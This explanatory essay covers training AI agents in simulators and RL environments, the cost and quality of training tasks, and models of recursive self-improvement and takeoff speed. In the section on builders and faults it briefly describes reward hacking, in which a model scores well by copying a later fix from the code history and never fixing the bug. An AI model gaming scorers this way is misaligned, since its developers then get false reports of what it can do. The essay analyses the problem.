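Suppose a robot has to hold up an object by squeezing it between two fingers, and the force it needs is 1 newton divided by the coefficient of friction. If the coefficient is always 1 in the simulator, the agent learns to squeeze with 1 newton. If the real coefficient is 0.5, the object needs 2 newtons, so the agent drops it. An agent that has practised with coefficients from 0.5 to 1 could always squeeze with 2 newtons. It would not drop the object anywhere in that range, but it might break something fragile, such as an egg. An agent with a memory can do better. Like AdA, it learns during the task which world it is in, by squeezing firmly at first, feeling how the object moves and then adjusting its grip.

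In 2018, OpenAI tested randomisation on a five-fingered robot hand that had to keep turning a block to match a series of target positions. Without randomisation, the agent needed about three years of simulated practice to master the task in the simulator. With it, the agent needed about 100 years, which took 50 hours of computing. Randomisation made the skill usable on the real hand, where the agent trained with it completed a median of 13 turns in a row, compared with zero for the agent trained without it. There was still a large transfer gap, as the same agent had a median of 50 in the simulator, the most the test allowed.

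A year later, the team used the hand to solve a Rubik's cube. This time a program widened the ranges automatically whenever the agent was doing well, and the agent practised for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. The hand completed the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and easier ones in 60%. A conventional algorithm chose the moves, so the agent learned only to handle the cube.

### Robots and cars

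Robots that walk or fly have since done much better. ANYmal, a four-legged robot from ETH Zurich, learned in simulation to cross rough ground. It completed a 2.2-kilometre mountain hike in 78 minutes, about as long as a hiking guide allows for people. In 2023, researchers at the University of Zurich described Swift, a racing drone that won 15 of 25 races against three champion human pilots. The Swift team made some real flights, measured where the drone's behaviour differed from the simulation and added those differences to the simulator. The agent then practised in the corrected version. A small amount of real data can help a lot with a job like this, because engineers can measure one drone on one course very carefully.

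Handling objects is harder, since each object has its own shape, weight and surface. Google DeepMind reported in 2024 that DemoStart, a method for training robot hands in simulation, succeeded more than 98% of the time on several simulated tasks. On a real robot hand, it succeeded 97% of the time at lifting and turning a cube, but only 64% of the time at pushing a plug into a socket. A small error in the simulated contact between two surfaces matters little when the robot holds a cube but can easily ruin an attempt to fit a plug.

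Robots meant to do many jobs still learn mainly from real demonstrations, which the SIMA Team describes as the usual practice for models that combine vision, language and action. One such model, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, learned household chores in 2025 partly from about 400 hours of data that mobile robots had collected in around 100 homes. It was also trained on data from other robots and from the web. It could then tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data.

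Simulation can add to such data. In 2025, a group from NVIDIA and the University of Texas at Austin found that adding simulated examples to real ones in training improved robots' performance on real tasks by an average of 38%, even when the simulation looked quite different from reality. The simulated examples reduced the need for real ones but did not remove it.

A robot can also learn its world model from its own experience. In 2022, Hafner and a group at Berkeley put an earlier version of Dreamer on a real four-legged robot, which learned to stand up and walk in an hour without a simulator. It practised mostly in a model it built from its own movements as it went. Dreamer 4 has not had a comparable test. Hafner and colleagues trained its world model on videos of a robot arm, and people could steer the imagined arm to pick things up or throw a bowl, but the experiment used no real robot.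 Google DeepMind gives one robotics example for Genie 4, in which a Gemini model plans a task in steps and Genie 4 generates video of them, but reports no success rate.

Some of the largest simulations are of driving. Apple's Gigaflow, published in 2025, can produce 42 years of driving experience an hour on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Its agent learned without any examples of human driving, by driving 1.6 billion kilometres among copies of itself. It outperformed earlier systems on three standard benchmarks, including scenes reconstructed from real traffic. In simulation, it drove for an average of 17.5 years between incidents. All of these tests took place on computers, so they don't measure how often it would crash on a real road.

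Waymo's own researchers studied 56.7 million miles driven by its driverless taxis on real roads, and estimated that the taxis had 85% fewer crashes involving serious injuries than human drivers would have had. The taxis learned from both simulation and extensive real driving, and the study cannot show how much each contributed. Waymo also began using Genie 3 in February 2026 to build a driving simulator, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google DeepMind Unveils Genie 4 For Real-Time AI Worlds With Built-In Audio*, which cites Wikipedia. Generated worlds could be particularly useful for rare, dangerous events, such as a fallen tree on a motorway.

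Checking the result still takes real driving. In the United States, road crashes kill a little over one person per 100 million miles driven. A company could therefore train a car in an afternoon but need years on the road to show that it causes fewer deaths than human drivers do.

### General ability or one family of tasks

XLand's agents are broadly skilled within one family of tasks. They can play games that nobody had planned, as long as those games use the same controls, objects and kinds of goal. Domain randomisation has produced narrower skills. A robot hand that has practised turning a block with a thousand different values for friction can still turn it when conditions change slightly, but it has not learned a different task, such as tying a knot.

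SIMA 2 comes closest to general ability, and most of its breadth appears to come from Gemini. It can follow instructions in French or German, although all its game training was in English. SIMA 1, which learned from many of the same games without a large language model, could do very little in new ones. But Gemini could hardly play at all without the game training. In the ten training environments, the small untrained version succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and a larger one on 7.0%, despite considerable work on their prompts. Gemini knew about campfires and tools from text, but it still had to learn how to walk up to a campfire and use it.

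The SIMA Team found that SIMA 2 scored lower than the original Gemini by 8% in programming, 15% in mathematics and 20% in science. If practice in virtual worlds improved a model's general ability, we might expect higher scores instead. The percentages are relative to the original model's score, so a model that had answered half the science questions correctly would now answer about 40% correctly. The team calls these losses minor, and they are small compared with those of some other models, which lose the ability to hold a conversation after training on actions.

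This test isn't decisive. Most of the training consisted of imitating people's key presses rather than the open-ended trial and error Clune had in mind. Practice in a virtual world also seems more likely to help with planning a route or repairing a machine than with a mathematics exam. A fairer experiment would take two copies of the same model, give only one of them practice in virtual worlds, and compare the two on practical tasks unlike any in those worlds.

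So far, these models have got their breadth from text, and training in virtual worlds has mainly added the ability to act. How much this shortens the path to general AI depends on whether general AI is defined to include the cognitive part of manual work.

AdA's result may matter more than SIMA 2's for the path from general AI to superintelligence, even though AdA can do far less, because a general AI that learned as quickly as AdA would spend less time waiting for real events. The experiments with AdA show that training can produce fast learning within one family of tasks, but not whether training in a wider range of worlds would extend it to tasks outside that family.

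## Whether enough training environments can be built

An agent needs copies of software, rather than simulated landscapes, to practise office work or AI research. Developers now use reinforcement learning in such copies to improve their main language models, and they need a great many copies. A shortage could delay general AI and, if it lasted, slow the takeoff that follows.

In a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain report on interviews with 18 people at AI laboratories and firms that build environments. They describe an environment as the software plus the actions a model can take in it, such as running code, clicking buttons or searching documents. A task adds an instruction and a scorer. One copy of a spreadsheet program might support hundreds of tasks, while a coding environment often contains only one task.

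### One bug fix, 64 attempts

Imagine a program for booking meeting rooms that lets two people book the same room if the first booking runs past midnight. The company's engineers fixed the fault last year, and their records still contain the code from just before the fix. According to ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier*, firms that supply training data spend huge amounts on company records of this kind, because each old bug comes with a known solution. One training step could run as follows:

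1. A program makes 64 separate copies of the old code, each with tools for reading files, editing them and running the software.
2. The model gets the same instruction in every copy, which is to stop the double bookings. It works on each copy independently, so the attempts differ.
3. The scorer runs two sets of tests. One set failed before the engineers' fix and should now pass, while the other checks that everything else still works. An attempt scores 1 if it passes both sets and 0 otherwise.
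4. The training algorithm compares each score with the group's average.
5. It adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the actions in successful attempts more likely and those in failed attempts less likely.

In GRPO, a common training method, the direction and strength of the adjustment depend on

A = (R − m) / σ

where R is the attempt's score, and m and σ are the average and standard deviation of all 64 scores. If 16 attempts succeed, m is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so A is about +1.7 for each success and −0.6 for each failure. The algorithm cannot tell which edit fixed the bug, so it reinforces everything the model did in a successful attempt, including the useless steps. Over many tasks, useless steps should turn up in failures about as often, and the effects should roughly cancel out.

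If all 64 attempts get the same score, A is zero and the model learns nothing, so a task must be neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%. At 1%, more than half of all groups of 64 would contain no success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a developer might drop the task. Developers therefore keep needing new, harder tasks as their models improve.

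### Why some work is hard to score

*Writing-Zero* (2025) places tasks on a spectrum, with mathematics and code at one end and creative writing at the other. A program can compare a mathematical answer with the correct one, or run code to test whether it works. Checking a solution is also usually much easier than finding one, so a scorer can be far simpler than the model it trains.

Even a simple scorer can be wrong, though. *UI-Mate* (2026), a paper on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, sets a minimum condition. If E₀ is the state of the software at the start and E* is a correctly finished state, the scorer R must satisfy

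R(E₀) = 0 and R(E*) = 1

A bad scorer can still meet this condition. For example, if the task is to email a report to a colleague, a scorer might check only whether the colleague has a new message. It would give 0 at the start and 1 after the correct email, but it would also give 1 after a blank email.

Management decisions are much harder to score. A company that opens an office in another country may not know for years whether the decision was wise. The result also depends on its rivals and the economy, and nobody can rerun those years without the new office. Research judgement is also hard to score. A scientist who picks one idea out of twenty may need months of experiments to test it, and a sensible choice can still fail.

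Developers can ask experts to score such work instead. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Dr Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now grades AI models' medical answers for the data company Mercor. Mercor's experts agree on a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and score the answers against it. This transfers some of their judgement to the model, along with the blind spots that Silver and Sutton warned about.

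Using an AI judge is cheaper but adds further errors. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) reports that standard AI judges, even with generated rubrics, consistently underrated expert human writing relative to fluent model-written text. Training on those scores would teach a model to write worse.

Code is only partly checkable too, since tests rarely measure whether a program is well designed. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites evidence that the software's maintainers would reject almost half the fixes that automatic scorers accept on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bugs. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

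### Builders, prices and faults

SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* counts more than 35 new companies that build environments. Some hire developers abroad to copy delivery services' websites for about $20,000 per site, and OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned a price of about $300,000 for a high-quality copy of a complex product such as the messaging service Slack. Single tasks mostly cost between $200 and $2,000. Exclusive use costs four or five times as much.

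Barber and Denain also cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks at $2,000 each, but it is small compared with the roughly $19 billion that OpenAI was expected to spend on computing for research and development in 2026. Investors expect the market to grow. Mercor bought Deeptune, which builds environments, in July 2026 (Riley, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, 2026). Mercor raised money in November at a valuation of $20 billion (PYMNTS, *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform*, 2026).

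Paying for more environments is easier than making sure they are good. The interviewees' main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. In the booking example, the model might search the code's history for a later version and copy the engineers' fix. It would score 1 and get better at searching histories instead of fixing code. Builders usually need many rounds of testing to close such loopholes. One researcher complained that many copied websites are buggy and were hastily made with AI. Others struggled to supervise growing numbers of contractors and to make sure they weren't having a language model do their work.

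Many of these people sell environments, so they have a reason to stress how hard good ones are to make. But the buyers complained about quality too.

### Existing software as a source of tasks

*The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) proposes "replication training" as a way to get many more tasks. The paper comes from Mechanize, a company that builds training environments and so has a commercial interest in the idea. In replication training, a model gets a detailed specification of an existing program and has to write a new one that behaves in exactly the same way. A scorer can then compare the two. The internet contains an enormous amount of software to copy, from small encryption tools to games, and copying a large program could take a person months.

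Barnett and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems. At five minutes each, these would take a person about six years without a break. They expected that reinforcement learning would need tasks that would take a person about 10,000 years before it used as much computing power as leading developers were then using to train models on text.

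That is about 88 million hours. If each task took a person eight hours, a developer would need 11 million tasks, at a cost of $22 billion if each cost $2,000. If each task were a month-long project of 160 hours, about 550,000 would be enough. Even at $20,000 each, they would cost $11 billion, half as much. Long tasks based on existing software could therefore ease the shortage considerably, if their scorers were sound.

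Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that writing thorough tests takes a lot of engineering, and that programmers rarely need an exact copy of a program. They also doubt that replication training would produce a good manager, or a good planner outside software. So even its proponents offer it as a way to automate programming, and other kinds of work would need some further method.

Two months later, the same three argued against cheap, mass-produced tasks in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025). They expected a typical attempt at a task to generate 500,000 tokens before long. At $15 per million tokens, 64 attempts would cost $480, and repeating them in five training runs would cost $2,400. A developer that saved money by using a $100 task might waste far more on computing. They predicted that within about a year, laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars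 per task and rely less on automatic generation.

This argument depends on the price of an attempt. If an attempt cost $1 instead of $7.50, the total would be only $320, and cheap tasks would make more sense. The prices Barber and Denain reported some months later were mostly lower than predicted.

### Environments that AI systems write

Automatic generation has also become more capable. *Agent World Model* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write 1,000 environments with ten tasks each, covering services such as shopping, travel and finance. For each environment, GPT-5 made up the tasks, built a database of the records they required, wrote functions an agent could call to read or change those records, and then wrote the checks for scoring. If the code crashed, GPT-5 received the error message and tried again. The process cost about $57 per hundred samples. However, the environments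 have no screens or buttons, so they are much simpler than a $20,000 copy of a website.

The researchers trained small open models on 526 of these environments and tested them on three outside benchmarks. The middle-sized model's score rose from 54 to 66 on calling software functions, from 26 to 33 on customer-service conversations and from 7 to 11 on tasks with real online services. It gained only about one point on the function-calling tasks that needed the most steps. Greater variety helped the smallest model, which got worse when trained on ten environments, improved substantially with 100 and improved further with 526.

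Two AI reviewers found bugs in 74% and 83% of a sample of 100 of the environments, and judged that 14% and 11.5% of the tasks were blocked. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that only 48.6% of the tasks on 500 generated websites were possible. The pages looked plausible but had broken links, missing buttons or prices that didn't match the database. Automatic checking and repair raised the share of possible tasks to 94.8%, and agents trained on the repaired sites did better on three established web benchmarks.

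Other researchers try to prevent such faults from the start. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) accepts a generated coding environment only if its own reference solution passes its tests. *AutoGym* (2026) starts with a blueprint of the valid solutions and then builds the environment, because tasks that a model writes in a single pass are often hard only in their wording. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes how agents can also create realistic bugs by deliberately breaking working software.

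These results are evidence that AI can increase the supply of environments for digital work. They are weaker evidence that a system can write environments for its own successor, because GPT-5 was far more capable than the small models that learned from its tasks. A successor needs tasks that are hard for a model at least as capable as the one writing them.

There are some signs that enough environments can be built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only 63% of the tasks GPT-5 had written. Of the longest tasks, 69% went unsolved by both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, although some of those may have been impossible. *SPADE* (2026) trains the model that designs environments together with the agent that practises in them, so that the tasks change as the agent improves. Clune's POET similarly matched obstacle courses to its robots, but SPADE's environments are programs rather than terrain with hills and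 gaps.

### From checkable tasks to judgement

Practice on mathematics and code might also improve work that nobody can score automatically. If the improvement is large enough, developers won't need to build environments for every kind of task. Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested this on a small language model. They gave each version 5,000 practice questions and changed only the type of question and the scorer. The scorer was either a program that checked the final answer or a reward model, a separate AI model trained to predict which responses people prefer.

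| Training | Mathematics | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval) | Open-ended requests (Arena-Hard) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, checked by a program | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Mathematics, scored by the reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Conversation, scored by the reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

The mathematics column gives the percentage of correct answers. The other two show how often an AI judge preferred the model's response to one from a reference model. Training on mathematics helped with open-ended requests, but training on conversation helped much more. A model trained on 46 times as many checkable questions, from many subjects, did not close the gap, scoring only 30.3 on AlpacaEval. Training on conversation also improved mathematics scores almost as much as training on mathematics did.

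Some of the gain from mathematics training may only reflect how poorly the untrained model answered requests. A second AI judge gave much lower marks to all the versions it rescored, but it also ranked conversation training first. Yin and colleagues used only small models and single replies, so the experiment cannot show whether a much larger model would learn to manage a project by practising on code. It does suggest that human preferences contain information that checkable answers lack.

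People in the industry also report mixed results on generalisation. Chetan Rane, who leads environments at the data company Scale AI, said there was proof of some generalisation but that it had "fundamental limitations" (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). His company benefits if developers need a separate environment for each skill. One founder told Barber and Denain that mathematics tasks were easy to make, but that training on them did not transfer as well as training on other tasks.

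### After coding is automated

How far skills transfer matters most once AI can do nearly all programming. Davidson, now at the research group Forethought, expects the supply of environments to keep up. As he describes it in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, automated researchers would write environments for the next generation of AI and search for an algorithm that learns from fewer examples. Such learning is possible, since a human teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Software is the easiest place to begin because AI companies have plenty of programmers and can check code automatically.

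Reed, a former researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, told Transformer that essential data would be missing even for AI research. Researchers have to choose experiments, coordinate many projects and run huge computing clusters, and much of their knowledge of how to do this is only in their heads. He imagines every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and explaining their work. Collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt at using them would probably fail, and such delays could lengthen takeoff by several years. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for leading developers, also said that a shortage of experts limits how fast it can work.

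In his own essay, Reed argues more broadly that even fully automated AI research would not quickly produce a system that was superhuman in most fields. He says most work has plenty of commentary but no record of the steps, which is like having to learn chess from articles about it. Better sample efficiency would not help, because there are no samples to learn from. He doesn't think simulation can supply them either, because success often depends on what customers, voters or rivals want, and they reveal this only by acting.

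Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies, much as Clune did, that an ability to learn can transfer to new tasks even when particular skills do not. For example, the algorithm behind AlphaZero mastered both chess and Go. Automated researchers could therefore develop an excellent learning algorithm on digital tasks and then apply it to other jobs. The algorithm would need no more examples of each job than a person does, and companies could gather those examples in a few months.

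Reed doubts that researchers could recognise an excellent general learner without a varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought answers that researchers would have some such problems, including AI research itself. AdA, the XLand agent that learned new tasks within minutes, only partly supports this answer, because all those tasks came from one family.

Forethought concedes that two things will slow progress after AI matches human researchers. Models will have surpassed the best human examples, so they will have to create better ones themselves. They will also invent techniques that no textbook or discussion forum explains, and at first they will understand these less well than the old ones. Forethought argues that these delays will lengthen every step of progress, but that each step will still take less time than the one before.

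Suppose ten successive improvements would otherwise take 12 months, 6, 3 and so on, or about 24 months in total. If missing data makes each one take 50% longer, the total rises to about 36 months. But if no improvement can take less than six months, because each needs new results from the real world, the first takes 12 months and the other nine take six each. The total is then 66 months, and progress stops accelerating after the second improvement.

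Forethought's conclusion therefore depends on the delays shrinking along with the steps. This seems plausible for explaining a new programming technique, since a faster AI can write the explanations faster, but much less plausible for learning whether a business strategy works. Both sides could be right if AI research accelerated while management, diplomacy and medicine improved slowly, in which case takeoff as a whole would take longer.

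The two sides disagree less about the period before general AI. Forethought accepts that missing data could delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code but little data showing good research judgement. Laboratories can create some of this missing data by recording their own researchers or building environments for each part of the job. But to score an agent's choice of experiment, they may have to run the experiment, which uses computing power that the automated researchers also need.

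## Whether automated AI research would speed itself up

AI systems could have all the training tasks they need and still run short of good ideas or of computers to test them on. The case for a hard takeoff depends on the systems improving faster than these shortages grow. Economists have expressed this as a condition they can check against data, although the data are poor. The condition matters most between general AI and superintelligence, when AI would do nearly all the research, but AI already helps to improve AI to a lesser extent on the path to general AI.

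### A model with one number

Let A be the quality of AI software, measured by how much work it gets out of a given amount of hardware. If A doubles, the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let R be all the research effort that has gone into the software so far. The model assumes that

A = R^r

so A doubles r times whenever R doubles. It also assumes that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of hardware, which makes the effort going in at any moment proportional to A. The rest follows in four steps:

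1. To double A, the researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r).
2. Since R is already that much larger when the next doubling begins, each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much new effort as the one before.
3. Twice as many researchers are available to supply it.
4. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before, which is the same as 2^((1−r)/r).

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the results are as follows.

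| r | New effort needed, compared with the previous doubling | First four doublings, in months | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 12, 24, 48, 96 | Progress keeps slowing |
| 1 | 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | Progress stays exponential |
| 1.2 | 1.8 times | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | All doublings fit into about 110 months |
| 2 | 1.4 times | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | All doublings fit into about 41 months |

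Ideas get harder to find in every row, including the last. When r is above 1, progress speeds up because the workforce grows faster than the difficulty of finding ideas.

The speed of takeoff depends on how big a boost automation gives at the start as well as on r. A value of r above 1 is not enough for a hard takeoff. If the first doubling takes 12 months, ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold improvement, would take more than six years at r = 1.2. But millions of automated researchers might get through the first doubling much faster than people could. If it took one month instead of 12, every time in the table would shrink by a factor of 12. Ten doublings would then take ten months at r = 1 and about two years at r = 0.8, even though progress would be slowing down throughout in the second case.

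The model leaves out several things that could slow progress. Automated researchers need hardware for experiments as well as for running copies of themselves, and new systems take time to train. The value of r may fall as the easiest ideas run out, and software may approach a limit beyond which it can't improve. The model also treats one better researcher as equivalent to several ordinary ones. Finally, it ignores the hardware that companies would keep adding, which would speed up progress.

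### Estimating r from the years of human research

Economists can't yet observe r when AI does all the research, so they estimate it from years when people did nearly all of it. If software quality and research effort both grow at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) collects the available figures. It assumes that research effort has roughly tripled each year, because staff numbers and computing power for experiments have both grown at about that rate.

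They found much less agreement about software. The usual measure is how quickly better software reduces the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of ability. Some estimates cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns from huge amounts of text. The table shows the r each estimate would imply if research effort tripled each year.

| Estimate | Yearly gain in software | Implied r | Second doubling, if the first takes 12 months |
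|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5 times | 0.37 | 39 months |
| Pretraining of the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.83 | 14 months |
| Pretraining, an earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 | 12 months |
| All stages of development | 3.5 times | 1.1 | 11 months |
| All stages, a newer estimate | 10 times | 2.1 | 8 months |

Cunningham and colleagues use the middle row, which puts r almost exactly on the threshold. Research effort is uncertain too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI coding systems had grown a hundredfold in six months. If total effort had grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, the middle estimate would give an r of about 0.7.

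Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, also got ranges on both sides of 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They warned that their measures of research effort and its results were very imperfect.

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, let r vary between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They assumed that full automation would immediately speed up software progress by between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8, and that software could improve by another 6 to 16 years' worth of recent AI progress before reaching its limits. They estimated about a 60% chance that more than three years of progress would happen in under a year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would.

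One reader objected on LessWrong that many of these inputs were little better than guesses. Half of the inputs behind the estimate of how much automation would speed up research came from asking five employees of AI laboratories, and the reader saw no justification for the figure for how much is lost when many researchers work in parallel. The reader worried that people would mistake the model's formality for evidence. This is a fair objection to the percentages, and Davidson and Houlden also said that their results depend heavily on guesswork. Their wide ranges are perhaps more informative than their conclusions. The ranges include both a short burst of progress that fades and a decade of progress in a few months.

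### More researchers or better ones

The simple model assumes that enough poor researchers can always replace a good one. Yudkowsky denied this, using the example of chimpanzees and humans, and Tadepalli (2026) also finds it implausible in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, therefore divides software progress into efficiency and capability. Efficiency is how much research AI can do with a given amount of computing power on tasks it has already mastered. Capability is the share of research tasks it can do. People do the rest, and because every kind of task is necessary, neither kind of progress can substitute for the other.

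If AI could do half of all research tasks, then with the values Tadepalli uses, even an unlimited number of copies would raise research output only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the limit would be about 370-fold. Greater capability raises the limit but doesn't add copies, so if efficiency stayed the same, the existing copies would be spread over more tasks.

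Efficiency and capability each have their own r, and the lower one determines whether progress keeps accelerating. Tadepalli estimates r at 1.07 for efficiency (95% range 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In many simulations that sampled each input from its range of uncertainty, research entered a self-sustaining acceleration 49% of the time. Efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the simulations.

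An r of 1.07 would also produce a very mild acceleration. In the simple model, each doubling would take about 4% less time than the one before, so if the first took 12 months, ten doublings would take about eight years. Some of the simulations that count as explosions may therefore be too slow at first to resemble a hard takeoff.

The result depends heavily on the disputed rate of software progress in the earlier table. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency gains led to an explosion, while 85% of those in the fastest fifth did. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. The 49% therefore mostly reflects how little people outside the companies know about efficiency.

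The estimate for capability has a different weakness. It comes from METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. On a set of software and research tasks, the time horizon has doubled every four to seven months. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* warns that a system's time horizon could grow without limit just because the system had become perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. Such a system might still lack creativity or the ability to learn from a few examples. If the remaining research tasks require those abilities, Tadepalli's figure for capability is too high.

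The simulations also leave out the computing power needed for training and experiments, which may be the more serious omission.

### When experiments need hardware

The compute objection to a fast takeoff driven by software alone is that adding researchers doesn't increase the number of experiments a cluster can run. If a cluster can run 100 useful tests of new ideas a week, a thousand times as many researchers will have more ideas and choose better tests, but they will still get only 100 results a week.

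Its strength depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a company minimizing its costs will use about σ% more computing power per researcher. If σ is above 1, the two inputs are substitutes, and more of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarce one limits the result.

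A standard formula combines research computing power K and labour L into effective research effort F:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

γ is the weight on computing power. The next table shows how much research effort grows as the number of researchers increases, with γ set to one half and the hardware fixed. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, so for that case effort is the square root of the product KL.

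| Increase in researchers | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 4.3 times |
| 1,000 times | Just under 2 times | 32 times | 266 times |
| 1,000,000 times | Just under 2 times | 1,000 times | About 250,000 times |

When σ is 0.5, multiplying the number of researchers by a million achieves barely more than multiplying it by ten. The columns differ little for a tenfold increase but enormously for a millionfold one, so experience with modest changes in staffing is weak evidence about the effect of suddenly adding a huge number of automated researchers.

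Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this changes the condition for an explosion. They split r into two parts, so that

r = λ / (1 − φ)

where λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work and φ is lower when ideas get harder to find faster. If σ is above 1, the usual condition applies and r has to exceed 1. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and progress can keep accelerating only if φ itself exceeds 1. That would mean each discovery made the next so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible.

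To estimate σ, they looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to changing prices between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Computing power became far cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought much more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which means that when researchers became twice as expensive relative to computing power, a company used about six times as much computing power per employee. On this estimate, automated researchers could largely make up for a shortage of hardware.

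A test on a tiny model may not show whether an idea will work in the largest ones, so in their second calculation Whitfill and Wu changed the input to the number of experiments near the size of the largest models that a company could afford. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments at all.

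The two calculations give different results because they use different prices for computing. Over the period, computing took a growing share of the companies' research costs. Raw computing power was getting cheaper relative to researchers, so by that price, the growing share suggests that companies were readily switching to it. But the largest models were growing so quickly that an experiment near their size was getting more expensive relative to researchers. By that price, the growing share suggests that companies kept paying for experiments because they had no good alternative.

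Neither result is reliable. The first uses somewhat better data, but adding the size of the largest models to the calculation changed the answer, which should not have happened if the first result described research correctly. The second relies on the very rough assumption that every company, in every year, spent a third as much on research computing as on training. Whitfill and Wu took that ratio from one report of OpenAI's spending in 2024. Applying it everywhere made the number of large experiments a company could run constant in their data, and they acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

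Epoch AI later estimated that only about 10% of OpenAI's computing power for research and development in 2024 went to final training runs, almost the reverse of the ratio Whitfill and Wu used. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Using the wrong ratio would not distort Whitfill and Wu's estimates if the actual ratio stayed the same over time, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

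Computing power might also limit progress after researchers have found a better algorithm. Cunningham and colleagues describe evidence that most past improvements helped large models much more than small ones. In an extreme version, an algorithm helps only developers with enough computing power to use it, so a company with a fixed cluster would soon gain nothing from better algorithms. But they also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to ever larger models because companies were building such models. In that case, if the hardware stopped growing, automated researchers could look for algorithms that suited it.

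The objection is strongest against a takeoff within a fixed stock of hardware. The world's AI computing capacity has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year and would presumably keep growing during a takeoff. If labour and experiments are close complements, research effort would grow roughly as fast as the hardware for experiments. That would still be fast progress by most standards, but wouldn't produce a thousandfold improvement in a few months. Revenue from better AI could also pay for more chips, but Cunningham and colleagues expect that feedback loop to be slower than the one in software.

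### How long each round takes

In the simple model, an improvement helps the researchers as soon as they make it, but real improvements arrive in rounds. A new training method, for instance, helps only after somebody has used it to train a model and put that model to work. Each round may last months. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and shows that it determines how extreme an explosion can be, much as the delay between neutrons set the pace in Yudkowsky's reactor.

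If every round takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can happen before any given date, so the table's infinite series of doublings is impossible, however large the gain from each round. If rounds can keep getting shorter, the total time depends on how quickly they shrink. When the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, the total still grows without limit, and a million rounds take about 14 years. When the first takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits into two years.

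Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. Some rounds are already short, since an AI can rewrite the program that supplies its instructions and tools in seconds. But rewriting that program repeatedly without changing the model would soon stop helping. Designing a better training method takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

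A minimum round time would slow the worked example only modestly. With r at 2, a first doubling of 12 months and one doubling per round, a three-month minimum would start to limit progress only after the fifth doubling, and ten doublings would take about 49 months instead of 40. The minimum would matter much more if automation sped up researchers so much that the first doubling took only a month of work. It would then delay every round from the beginning, unless the researchers could combine several doublings' worth of improvements in the next model.

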